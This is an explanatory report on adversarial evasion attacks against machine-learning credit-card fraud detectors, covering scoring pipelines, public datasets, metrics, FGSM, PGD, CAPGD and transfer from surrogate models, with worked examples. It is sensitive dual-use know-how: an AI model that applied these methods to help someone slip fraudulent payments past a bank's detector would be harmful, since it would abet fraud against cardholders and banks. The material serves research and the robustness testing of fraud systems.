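# Transferable adversarial attacks on credit-card fraud detectors

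## How a card-fraud detector scores a transaction, and what an evasion attack is

Card-fraud detection is the automatic screening of card payments for ones that the cardholder did not authorise. Payment companies process millions of transactions a day, too many for staff to check, and only a tiny share are fraudulent. Machine-learning models therefore do most of the screening, and people review the few payments that the models flag. Even so, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts global losses from card-payment fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024.

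A fraud detector can miss a fraudulent payment because its training data had no examples of that kind, or because someone altered the payment so that the model would classify it as legitimate. The second case is an adversarial attack. Researchers in image recognition showed in the 2010s that small, calculated changes to a picture can make a trained model misclassify it, and the same idea applies to a row of transaction data. The attack is transferable if an alteration computed against one model also works against another, which the attacker may never have seen.

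### One payment, from the terminal to the investigator

Suppose that a thief uses a stolen card number to spend €480 at an online electronics shop. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe five layers of control for such a payment, modelled on their industrial partner's system. First, the terminal checks with the card issuer within milliseconds that the card is active, that the balance covers the purchase, and that there have not been too many attempts. The payment is then checked against blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements, such as "deny any internet purchase from an unsecured site". These rules use only the data that arrives with the payment, not the card's history. A payment that passes them goes through.

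In this design, the machine-learning model runs only after the issuer has authorised the payment. The thief therefore gets one successful purchase, and detecting it lets the issuer block the card before the next fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* uses the same order and runs the model in "near real-time". By contrast, in *ARMS* (2020), which deals with managing the rules of such systems, the model scores the payment first, and rules then accept it, raise an alert or decline it. In *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026), a high score can halt the payment itself.

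The model takes a row of numbers as input. Some are raw features, which come with the payment or describe the card and the shop, such as amount, time, merchant, card brand and merchant country. Alone, these are weak evidence of fraud, since many honest people spend €480 on electronics. The system therefore adds aggregated features, computed from past transactions of the same card or terminal, such as average spend over the past week, number of purchases per day and location of the last few purchases. If the card is usually used for €30 purchases close to home, these features show that the €480 purchase is unusual.

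Investigators' rules and a model then score the row. The rules cover patterns investigators already know. For example, one rule from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assigns a fraud score of 0.95 when the previous purchase took place on another continent less than an hour earlier. The model covers the rest by estimating the probability of fraud, which in our example is 0.20.

Whether 0.20 is high depends on the decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a payment. It usually sits far below 0.5. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, explain why: a model that has seen almost nothing but genuine payments in training gives low scores to nearly everything, and the operator compensates by lowering the bar. With a threshold of 0.10, the system flags our payment although the model puts the odds at four to one that it is genuine. Some operators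 choose the threshold during testing and then leave it alone. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead model the alerts as the k riskiest payments of the day, where k is the number that investigators have time to check, so that the effective threshold moves with the traffic. (They concede that real systems raise alerts as payments arrive, without waiting to rank a whole day.)

Investigators are the last layer. They call the cardholder and label the payment genuine or fraudulent, and the label goes back into the training data. This work is slow, and investigators start to ignore alerts if too many are false. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), operators also send a random sample of payments to review, regardless of score, to find types of fraud the model misses. Outside that sample, probably no one will see a fraud that scores below the threshold until the cardholder reads the statement.

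Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraudster does not need to make an altered payment look natural to a person, although someone attacking an image classifier usually does need to make the altered image look natural. Cartella and colleagues were considering a system with more manual checking, and they tried to avoid changing the fields that operators inspect most.

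### The models behind the score

Logistic regression is the simplest model in this literature. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant. The sum is the logit, z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a probability. Our payment's score of 0.20 corresponds to a logit of −1.4, and a threshold of 0.10 to a logit of about −2.2. To pass, the thief has to lower the logit by 0.8, and anyone who knows the weights can see which features to change.

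A neural network stacks several layers of such weighted sums. Between layers it applies a nonlinear function to each sum, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this step, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With it, the network can represent combinations that logistic regression cannot, such as a large amount mattering only at night. Both models have a gradient with respect to their input, which is a list of slopes, one per feature, that gives how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. Many of the best-known attacks compute this gradient and move the row along it.

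A decision tree instead applies a chain of yes-or-no tests on single features (is the amount above €200? has the card paid more than three times today?), and the row follows the answers down to a leaf, which holds a value. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the rows and with random subsets of the features, and takes their vote or average. Gradient boosting, best known through the XGBoost implementation, grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes how the model then adds the leaf values of all trees and puts the sum through the same squeezing formula as logistic regression. Three trees with leaf values of −1.1, −0.6 and +0.3 also sum to −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20.

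Now lower the amount from €480 to €460. Unless some tree has a test between those two values, the row lands in exactly the same leaves and the score does not move at all. If one does, the score jumps. As Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, put it, these models are step functions, and the gradient does not exist: the slope is zero on each flat step and undefined at the edges, so it gives an attacker no direction to follow. (The "gradient" in "gradient-boosted" belongs to the training procedure. It is a slope with respect to the model's predictions, not its inputs.)

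A model without gradients can still be evaded. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, searched directly for the nearest misclassified input and found both random forests and boosted trees "extremely susceptible". They tested models that recognise handwritten digits, so their result doesn't show how easily a fraud model can be evaded. When a gradient attack leaves XGBoost untouched in a benchmark, Zeng and colleagues do not count the result as evidence of robustness, because the attack doesn't apply to XGBoost.

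Tree-based models remain common in fraud detection because they do well on tables that mix amounts, counts and categories, and newer neural networks for such tables do not consistently beat them. They also run quickly, which is why *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* uses them for live payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues chose random forests because several earlier studies had found that they performed best on card fraud. An attack that works only on neural networks would therefore miss many of the detectors banks use.

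### The public datasets

Banks do not publish their transactions, so most research on attacks relies on a few public datasets. Three are relevant here, and their sizes come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Rows | Share of frauds | Original features | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle/ULB | 284,807 | 0.17% | 30 | Real card payments, anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | 392 | Real online payments, partly masked |
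| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 11 | Simulated card payments |

The Kaggle/ULB dataset is named after the Université Libre de Bruxelles and Kaggle, the competition site that hosts it. It covers two days of European card payments from September 2013, including 492 frauds (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015, *creditcard*). Only the time and amount keep their original values. The other 28 features, V1 to V28, are the output of principal component analysis.

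Principal component analysis replaces a table's columns with new ones, called components, each a weighted sum of the old columns. It chooses the weights for the first component so that it varies as much as possible from row to row. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For example, weekly spend and weekly number of purchases tend to rise together, so if both are put on a common scale, the first component is roughly their sum and the second roughly their difference. Anyone who has the weights can recover the original columns. The publishers withheld the weights and the original column names, so nobody outside can tell what V14 measures or what a thief would have to do to change it. The dataset also doesn't identify cards, so researchers cannot recompute a card's history from it.

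The columns also differ greatly in spread. The standard deviation is about 250 for the amount and 0.33 for the narrowest anonymised feature, so a shift of two units is trivial for the amount but very large for that feature.

IEEE-CIS comes from a Kaggle competition on which the engineering society IEEE partnered with the payment company Vesta, according to NVIDIA. Its columns include the amount in dollars, a product code and several fields about the card, although the provider masked the meaning of some of them, according to *Py*, the Actuaries Institute's worked example on the same data. Sparkov's columns are all readable and include the purchase category, the cardholder's state and the merchant's location. But a program generated the payments, so results on Sparkov describe fraud as that program simulates it.

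### Why accuracy misleads

A model that flags nothing at all is right on 99.83% of the Kaggle/ULB rows. Any real detector has to be judged against that figure, and some look worse. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the set, tested it on the rest, and reported an accuracy of 0.99, a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.92. They give rates and not counts, but a fifth of the data holds about 98 frauds, and the approximate counts follow by arithmetic:

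| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Genuine | 439 | 56,425 | 56,864 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags, 90 of 98. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, 90 of 529, so about five alerts in six are false. Accuracy is the share of all payments that the detector classifies correctly. Here it is 99.2%, lower than the accuracy of the model that flags nothing.

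Accuracy is misleading during an attack. When Fok and colleagues altered the frauds that this model had caught, its recall fell to 0.56, and it missed 43 frauds instead of 8. Its accuracy still rounded to 0.99, because 35 more errors make little difference among nearly 57,000 transactions.

Accuracy can also mislead researchers when they compare models. *A machine learning based credit card fraud detection using the GA algorithm* compares five. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, has the lowest accuracy (98.81%) but the highest recall (81.41%), while logistic regression reaches 99.90% accuracy but misses almost half of the frauds. Recall alone would be misleading too, because only about one in ten of the payments that naive Bayes flags is a fraud.

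Recall and precision both depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the PR-AUC. It equals 1 if every fraud scores above every genuine payment, and about 0.0017 on this dataset if the scores are random. Zeng and colleagues use it as their main metric. The more familiar AUC is the probability that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment. False alarms affect it less because it measures them as a share of all genuine payments, and the 439 false alarms in the table are under 1% of those.

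Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer card precision, the share of the k cards checked in a day that turn out to be compromised, where k depends on staffing. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of that day's 50 compromised cards. Card precision is 0.4, and the highest possible value that day is 0.5.

### Evasion, and what it is not

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of scoring so that a trained model misclassifies it. In Cartella and colleagues' notation, M is the model together with its threshold, and M(t) = 1 if it flags transaction t and 0 if it lets it pass. The attacker starts from a fraud with M(t) = 1 and looks for a change p such that M(t + p) = 0. The altered transaction, t + p, is the adversarial example. Its score only has to fall below the detector's threshold. Standard attack software did poorly against Cartella and colleagues' fraud model because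 it assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the score fell below that, while the detector, whose threshold was lower, still flagged the payment. The choice of p is also limited, since a thief can choose the amount but not the card's past spending.

How the attacker finds p depends on what they know about the detector. In a white-box attack, they know the model's parameters, such as the weights of a logistic regression, and can calculate p from them. In a black-box attack, they don't know the parameters and must find p by learning from the detector's responses or without seeing any responses. Many cases fall in between. For example, Lunghi and colleagues, in *FRAUD-RLA*, consider it realistic that a fraudster knows how a bank builds its features but not the current weights, which change with every retraining.

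An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the detector can train a surrogate model to stand in for it. The attacker knows all of the surrogate's parameters and attacks it instead, hoping that the resulting adversarial examples will also fool the target model, the real detector. Training a surrogate requires labelled data. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, describe attackers who get the labels by querying the target many times. Cartella and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training set, which is a strong assumption in card fraud because such data are hard to get.

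In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker plants or changes training records so that the model learns the wrong thing. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) consider this a minor threat to fraud detectors because the training set is not online, and even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough payments to matter among the huge number that a processor handles each day. However, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that a payment nobody disputes within a set period enters the training data as genuine. A successful evasion that the cardholder never notices would therefore also poison the training data very slightly.

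A model trained on last year's payments gradually becomes less accurate even without an attack, because cardholders buy differently during holidays and fraudsters move on to new schemes. Researchers call this concept drift, and operators respond by retraining the model, daily in the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe. Fraudsters' ordinary adaptation is part of drift. This report calls it evasion when someone uses a model, either the detector itself or a surrogate, to choose the changes. Banks can find the two hard to tell apart because both reduce recall. The drop is also detected late, since the labels for most missed frauds arrive only when cardholders complain, which can take weeks.

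## Gradient attacks when the attacker knows the model

A white-box attacker can calculate how each change to a fraudulent payment would affect its score. Few fraudsters know enough about a bank's detector to do this. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, still uses this setting because it shows the worst damage an attacker could do. Attackers who know much less can do the same calculations on a surrogate model.

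### The gradient of the loss

A model's loss measures how badly its score for a row fits the row's correct label. Logistic regression and neural networks usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a fraud with score p is J = −ln p. The loss is 0.15 if the model gives the fraud a score of 0.86, and 2.3 if the score is 0.1.

Training software computes how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss changes with each feature of the row. These slopes form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇J. If the slope for a feature is −0.1, lowering that feature by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.001. The attacker wants to raise the loss because the loss on a fraud is high exactly when its score is low. For a neural network, standard software gets all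 the slopes from one backward pass through the layers, so the gradient takes little more computation than scoring the row.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack that uses this gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They designed it for image classifiers, but the formula applies to any row of numbers:

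x* = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original row, x* is the adversarial example, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one feature. The sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so every feature with a non-zero slope moves by exactly ε, however steep the slope. The attacker has no reason to move a feature less, because the budget limits each feature separately and a smaller change to one doesn't allow a larger change to another.

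For logistic regression, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect. The logit is z = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is the constant, and the score is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a fraud, the loss is −ln σ(z), and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)). The logit in turn changes by w per unit of x, so

∇J = −(1 − σ(z))·w

The factor 1 − σ(z) varies between payments, but it is always positive, so it doesn't affect the signs. FGSM therefore gives x* = x − ε·sign(w), which moves every fraud by the same vector. Features with positive weights fall by ε and those with negative weights rise by ε, so the new logit is z − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact in this case, meaning that no other change within the budget lowers the logit more.

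A model with three features has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and bias b = −1. For a fraud x = (2.5, −1, 1), the logit is 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.8, and the score is 0.86. The absolute weights sum to 1.6, so each unit of ε lowers the logit by 1.6.

| ε | Altered row | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.5, −1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.858 |
| 0.5 | (2, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| 1.125 | (1.375, 0.125, −0.125) | 0 | 0.500 |
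| 1.2 | (1.3, 0.2, −0.2) | −0.12 | 0.470 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1, −1) | −1.4 | 0.198 |

With a decision threshold of 0.5, the fraud passes when its logit drops below 0, which requires an ε just above 1.8/1.6 = 1.125. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a logit of −1.39, so the attacker needs an ε of about 1.99. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the required change over three-quarters larger, but it also causes more false alarms.

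The same arithmetic gives the recall under attack without running the attack. A fraud stays flagged only if its original logit exceeded the threshold's logit by more than ε‖w‖₁. In the example, with ε = 1, the attack reduces recall as much as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.83 would. The attack lowers the logits of all frauds by the same amount, so frauds with similar logits fall below the threshold at similar values of ε. This may explain why He and colleagues often saw the attack's success rate against logistic regression jump at a particular ε.

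Random changes of the same size have far less effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that zero-mean noise does not change the logit on average, because the effects of different features cancel out. If a model has 30 features of equal weight, random shifts of ±ε typically move the logit up or down by about 5.5 times the effect of shifting one feature, while FGSM lowers it by 30 times that effect. Careful evaluations therefore include a noise test. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, tests random noise with the same budget as the attack, to separate the effect of the attack's calculation from the model's general sensitivity to change.

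For a given ε and average weight, the drop in the logit is proportional to the number of features, which makes images easy targets. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using pixel values between 0 and 1. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Those images have 784 pixels, while the Kaggle/ULB card data have 30 features, so with the same average weight, an attacker on the card data would need an ε about 26 times as large to get the same drop.

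### Budgets that are too large and gradients that vanish

The new logit, z − ε‖w‖₁, has no lower limit, so a large enough ε makes every fraud pass. A success rate of 100% therefore means little unless the researchers state the ε and show that it was reasonable. The logit does have a lower limit if the software clips the altered row, which means holding each feature within a set range. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, describes clipping as an option for FGSM. Once every feature has reached the edge of its range, raising ε further has no effect.

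FGSM can also fail for a numerical reason. The factor 1 − σ(z) is never zero on paper, but it can be zero in a computer. To get the score, the software adds e^(−z) to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, e^(−z) is too small to register once the logit exceeds about 17. The computed score is then exactly 1, the factor is exactly 0, and so is every slope. The sign of zero is zero, and FGSM returns the row unchanged for any ε. (In 64-bit arithmetic the same thing happens at a logit of about 37.)

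Suppose a fraud in the worked example had a logit of 20. By the formula, its score falls below a threshold of 0.5 once ε exceeds 12.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, FGSM never moves it, so a researcher who counts successful attacks would record it as robust. If a fifth of all frauds had such extreme scores, measured recall would fall as ε grew and then level off at 20%, whereas correctly calculated recall would fall to zero. Columns with very large raw values can push a model's logits this high.

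Researchers have mistaken the failure of a gradient attack for robustness before. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined defensive distillation, a training method that others had proposed as protection against attacks. The method made image classifiers extremely confident. The absolute values of a network's logits summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 without it. FGSM failed on these networks because almost all the gradients were zero. An attack that used the logits directly succeeded on every image tested, so the method had hardly made the networks more robust.

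In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found the same problem in another image model. When they divided the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its classifications, an attack that had failed began to work.

The gradient of the loss can shrink when a fraud detector is confident, so the attacker, or the bank's own tester, takes the gradient of the logit instead. In logistic regression this gradient is the weight vector w, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

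### Why ε needs a scale

All pixels in an image use the same scale, so one limit can sensibly apply to all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, chose an ε of 0.007 because it matched the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. A payment table has no common unit, since one column may hold euros, another seconds and a third a count of purchases.

Most researchers first standardise the columns by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε is measured in standard deviations. On the Kaggle/ULB data, an ε of 1 lets the amount change by about 250 and the narrowest anonymised feature by 0.33. On the raw columns, the same ε lets both change by 1.

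The choice of scale changes the attack even when the model stays the same. Suppose that the worked example used standardised columns, that its first feature is an amount with a standard deviation of €250, and that the other two have standard deviations of 0.33 and 1. An engineer can rewrite the model for the raw columns by dividing each weight by the column's standard deviation and adjusting the constant. The new weights are 0.0032, −1.52 and 0.3, and every payment gets the same score as before. The fraud now passes a threshold of 0.5 at an ε just above 0.99, instead of 1.125. The two values look similar, but the changes behind them are very different:

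| Feature | Change with standardised columns (ε = 1.125) | Drop in logit | Change with raw columns (ε = 0.99) | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | −€281 | 0.90 | −€0.99 | 0.003 |
| Second feature | +1.1 standard deviations | 0.56 | +3.0 standard deviations | 1.50 |
| Third feature | −1.1 standard deviations | 0.34 | −1.0 standard deviation | 0.30 |

On the raw columns, the attacker lowers the amount by less than a euro, and changing the second feature produces most of the attack's effect. Fok and colleagues applied an ε of 2.2 to raw columns of the Kaggle/ULB data. That is under 1% of a standard deviation for the amount but more than six standard deviations for the feature with the smallest spread.

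He and colleagues use a third convention, which rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. ε is then a share of the column's range, and the largest ε they test, 1, lets any feature cross its whole range. In a skewed column, even a small ε allows a large change. If the largest payment in a dataset is €25,000, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of about €2,500. Zeng and colleagues also set ε to 0.1 in their main tests, but on standardised columns, where it would allow a change of only €25 if the standard deviation were €250.

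### Neural networks and projected gradient descent

Logistic regression applies the same weights to every payment. In a neural network that replaces negative sums with zero, the logit is a linear function of the inputs within each region of the input space, but the weights of that function change from one region to the next. The direction that lowers the score therefore depends on the payment, and it can change as the attacker alters the payment.

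A network with one input can show both effects. Let x be the standardised logarithm of the amount, and let the logit be z = 2|x| − 1. Two hidden neurons can represent this, one active for positive x and one for negative. The network treats both very large and very small payments as suspicious, which is plausible because thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase. A fraud at x = 1 and a fraud at x = −1 both score 0.73. To lower the score, the attacker has to decrease the first amount and increase the second.

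With an ε of 1, FGSM moves the fraud from x = 1 to x = 0, where the score is 0.27. With an ε of 2, it moves the fraud to x = −1, where the score is back to 0.73. The larger budget makes the attack fail because FGSM computes the slope only at the starting point and then takes the whole step, even if the slope reverses along the way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) divides the change into smaller steps and measures the slope again before each one:

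1. Start at the original row, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each feature by a small step α in the direction given by the sign of its slope.
4. If a feature is now more than ε away from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each round of PGD computes x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇J(x_t))), where Π is the projection. In the example, with ε = 2 and α = 0.5, PGD moves the fraud from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, and the score falls from 0.73 to 0.50 and then to 0.27.

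Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD as the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Repeated FGSM already existed as the basic iterative method, which starts from the original row. To check whether PGD might get stuck at a poor solution, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with similar losses and no outliers. From this evidence on a few image networks, they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

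Repeated steps made attacks more effective in Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A network that they had trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A test with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. They also cite an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at an ε of 0.7, on pixels between 0 and 1. Any ε above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so the attack in that study must have been weak.

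For logistic regression, the signs of the gradient never change, so every PGD step points the same way, and PGD can at best reach the row that FGSM reaches in one step. It may fall short of that row. He and colleagues describe PGD with ten steps of ε/10 from a random start. With these settings, a feature that starts on the wrong side of its original value cannot reach the limit in ten steps, and on average the logit falls by only three-quarters as much as with FGSM.

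It is less clear how much repeated steps help against neural networks on tabular data. He et al. attacked logistic regression and three kinds of neural network on eleven datasets, none of which contained card payments. On several of the purely numerical datasets, FGSM and PGD had almost the same success rate at every ε. Logistic regression was usually the easiest model to fool, although the reported success rate also counts rows that the model got wrong before the attack. On a breast cancer dataset, PGD did better than FGSM against two of the networks, and for one of them the success rate sometimes fell as ε rose. He et al. suspect unreliable gradients, but for FGSM, overshooting as in the example above would produce the same pattern.

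Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that one step so often suffices because neural networks behave almost linearly around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following the straight line from an image to its FGSM version, and found that the line crosses many linear patches. That contradicts the theory as stated. One step can still succeed because FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, which can stay the same along the line even if the slopes' sizes differ between patches.

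### The attacks in use now

PGD requires the researcher to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It starts at 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. Croce and Hein combined it with other attacks and tested more than 50 image models from published papers. In all but one case, the accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported.

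They also proposed a new loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, which prevents vanishing gradients. But its formula uses the third-largest logit, so it doesn't work for a fraud detector with only two classes. Using the gradient of the logit prevents vanishing gradients in that case.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) adapted Auto-PGD to tabular data. Their version, CAPGD, also keeps the altered row consistent with rules that link the columns. The five neural networks they tested on a credit-scoring dataset had accuracies between 66% and 70%. An earlier constrained form of PGD with a fixed schedule of step sizes did not reduce any of these accuracies, while CAPGD reduced them to between 0.2% and 55.5%. CAPGD made several changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adaptive step sizes contributed.

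CAPGD is now the strongest candidate for a standard gradient attack on tabular neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least be tested against CAPGD combined with a search method, and in 2026 Zeng and colleagues chose it as their main white-box attack on fraud detectors. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses a constrained form of PGD. Plain FGSM and PGD remain common baselines, although *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) objects that limiting the size of the change does not preserve the correlations between columns.

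Other attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, look for the shortest overall change instead of changing every feature by the maximum allowed. For logistic regression, the shortest change moves each feature in proportion to its weight. In the worked example, that change is (−1.47, +0.92, −0.55), whereas FGSM needs a shift of 1.125 in every feature. In tests by He and colleagues, these attacks kept altered rows closer to the originals but fooled the models less reliably, and Carlini and Wagner's sometimes did barely better than random noise.

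Researchers have not agreed on how to report the results of these attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) still calls the lack of evaluation standards a central problem for tabular data. Even two tests of the same attack, CAPGD, can use different budgets. Zeng and colleagues let each feature change by up to 0.1, whereas Simonetto and colleagues limit the length of the whole change to 0.5. Under the second limit, an attacker can change 30 features by about 0.09 each or a single feature by 0.5.

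## Transfer: when an example made against one model fools another

An altered transaction that fools a surrogate model will not necessarily fool the target detector, which may weight the same features differently or, if it is a random forest, have no gradient. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made against a surrogate that also fool the target, but researchers disagree about which examples to count.

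### What the transfer rate is a share of

Suppose that a researcher alters 100 frauds. Before the alteration, the target flagged 80 of them and missed the other 20. After it, 60 of the rows fool the surrogate and 50 get past the target. The same experiment can then produce three transfer rates:

| Denominator | Rows | Rows that get past the target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frauds attacked | 100 | 50 | 50% |
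| Frauds that fooled the surrogate | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Frauds that the target flagged before alteration | 80 | 32 | 40% |

The rate over all attacked frauds includes those that the target would have missed anyway, so an attack that changed nothing would still score 20%. The rate over frauds that fooled the surrogate is useful to an attacker who tries each row on the surrogate first and discards the failures. However, it hides the number of failures. If only two rows fooled the surrogate and both got past the target, the rate would be 100%. For a bank, the most useful denominator is the frauds that the target had flagged, because the alteration caused every success among them. (In the example, the alteration also makes the target catch two frauds that it had missed, so recall falls by 30 points, from 80% to 50%.)

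The choice of which cases to count matters in real data. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked models that classify loans, web addresses and intensive-care patients. On the patient records, a random forest had a recall of only 49.3% before any attack, so it already missed 50.7% of the positive cases. Examples made against a neural network called RLN lowered its recall to 46.9%. The forest then missed 53.1% of all the positive cases attacked, but the attack added only a net 2.4 points to that figure, equal to about 5% of the cases the forest had caught.

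Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this problem by keeping only inputs that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. They also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. If 50 of 100 frauds transferred and a white-box attack got 80 past the target, the normalised rate would be 50/80, or 63%. This rate helps distinguish a badly matched surrogate from a target that is hard to fool even with a white-box attack. A single percentage, such as the 94% that Fok and colleagues report for card data, is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

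### Why examples carry over

Researchers observed transfer before they could explain it. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow studied it across neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. (A support vector machine, or SVM, places its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples of the two classes.) *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) explains that the three researchers separated intra-technique transfer, between two models of the same kind, from cross-technique transfer, such as when an attack computed on a neural network fools a decision tree. In a related test by Papernot and others, over 80% of the examples made against a surrogate fooled the target, according to *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017).

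Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave the account that later work most often tests itself against. They start from the target's loss on the altered row. For a small change, the rise in that loss is roughly the change multiplied by the target's gradient, feature by feature, and summed. If the attacker limits the length of the whole change to ε, the best change against the surrogate points along the surrogate's gradient. The rise in the target's loss is then

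Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same and cos θ is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target is the three-feature logistic regression from the worked example, with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), and the attacker's surrogate has weights (0.6, −0.7, −0.2). The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.82, so a change computed on the surrogate lowers the target's logit by 82% as much as a white-box change of the same length.

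FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, and the surrogate has the wrong sign for the third feature. Each unit of ε therefore lowers the target's logit by 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0 instead of 1.6. To get the fraud with a logit of 1.8 classified as legitimate at a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs an ε just above 1.8, compared with 1.125 for a white-box attacker. If the surrogate had all three signs right, the attack would work as well as one using the target's own weights, even if the sizes of the surrogate's weights were wrong.

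The length of the target's gradient depends on how the bank trained the model. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, produces smoother models with smaller gradients. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient lengths across different kinds of model. The measure is imperfect even for models of the same kind. Halving all the weights and the constant of a logistic regression halves its gradient, but a threshold of 0.5 still flags the same payments.

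Demontis and colleagues add a condition that concerns only the surrogate, the variability of its loss. They measure how much the loss at a given row changes when the surrogate is trained on different samples of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a dip in the score that comes only from the particular rows in the attacker's sample and is absent in the target, which was trained on other rows.

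An accurate model can still be a poor surrogate. Han and Rubinstein trained two SVMs that score a row by its similarity to stored training rows, with similarity fading faster with distance in one than in the other. Both classified every test row in a toy dataset correctly. A gradient attack from two starting rows reached the decision boundary of the model with the slower fade. On the other model, the same attack moved the rows away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it, because the score was almost flat between the training rows.

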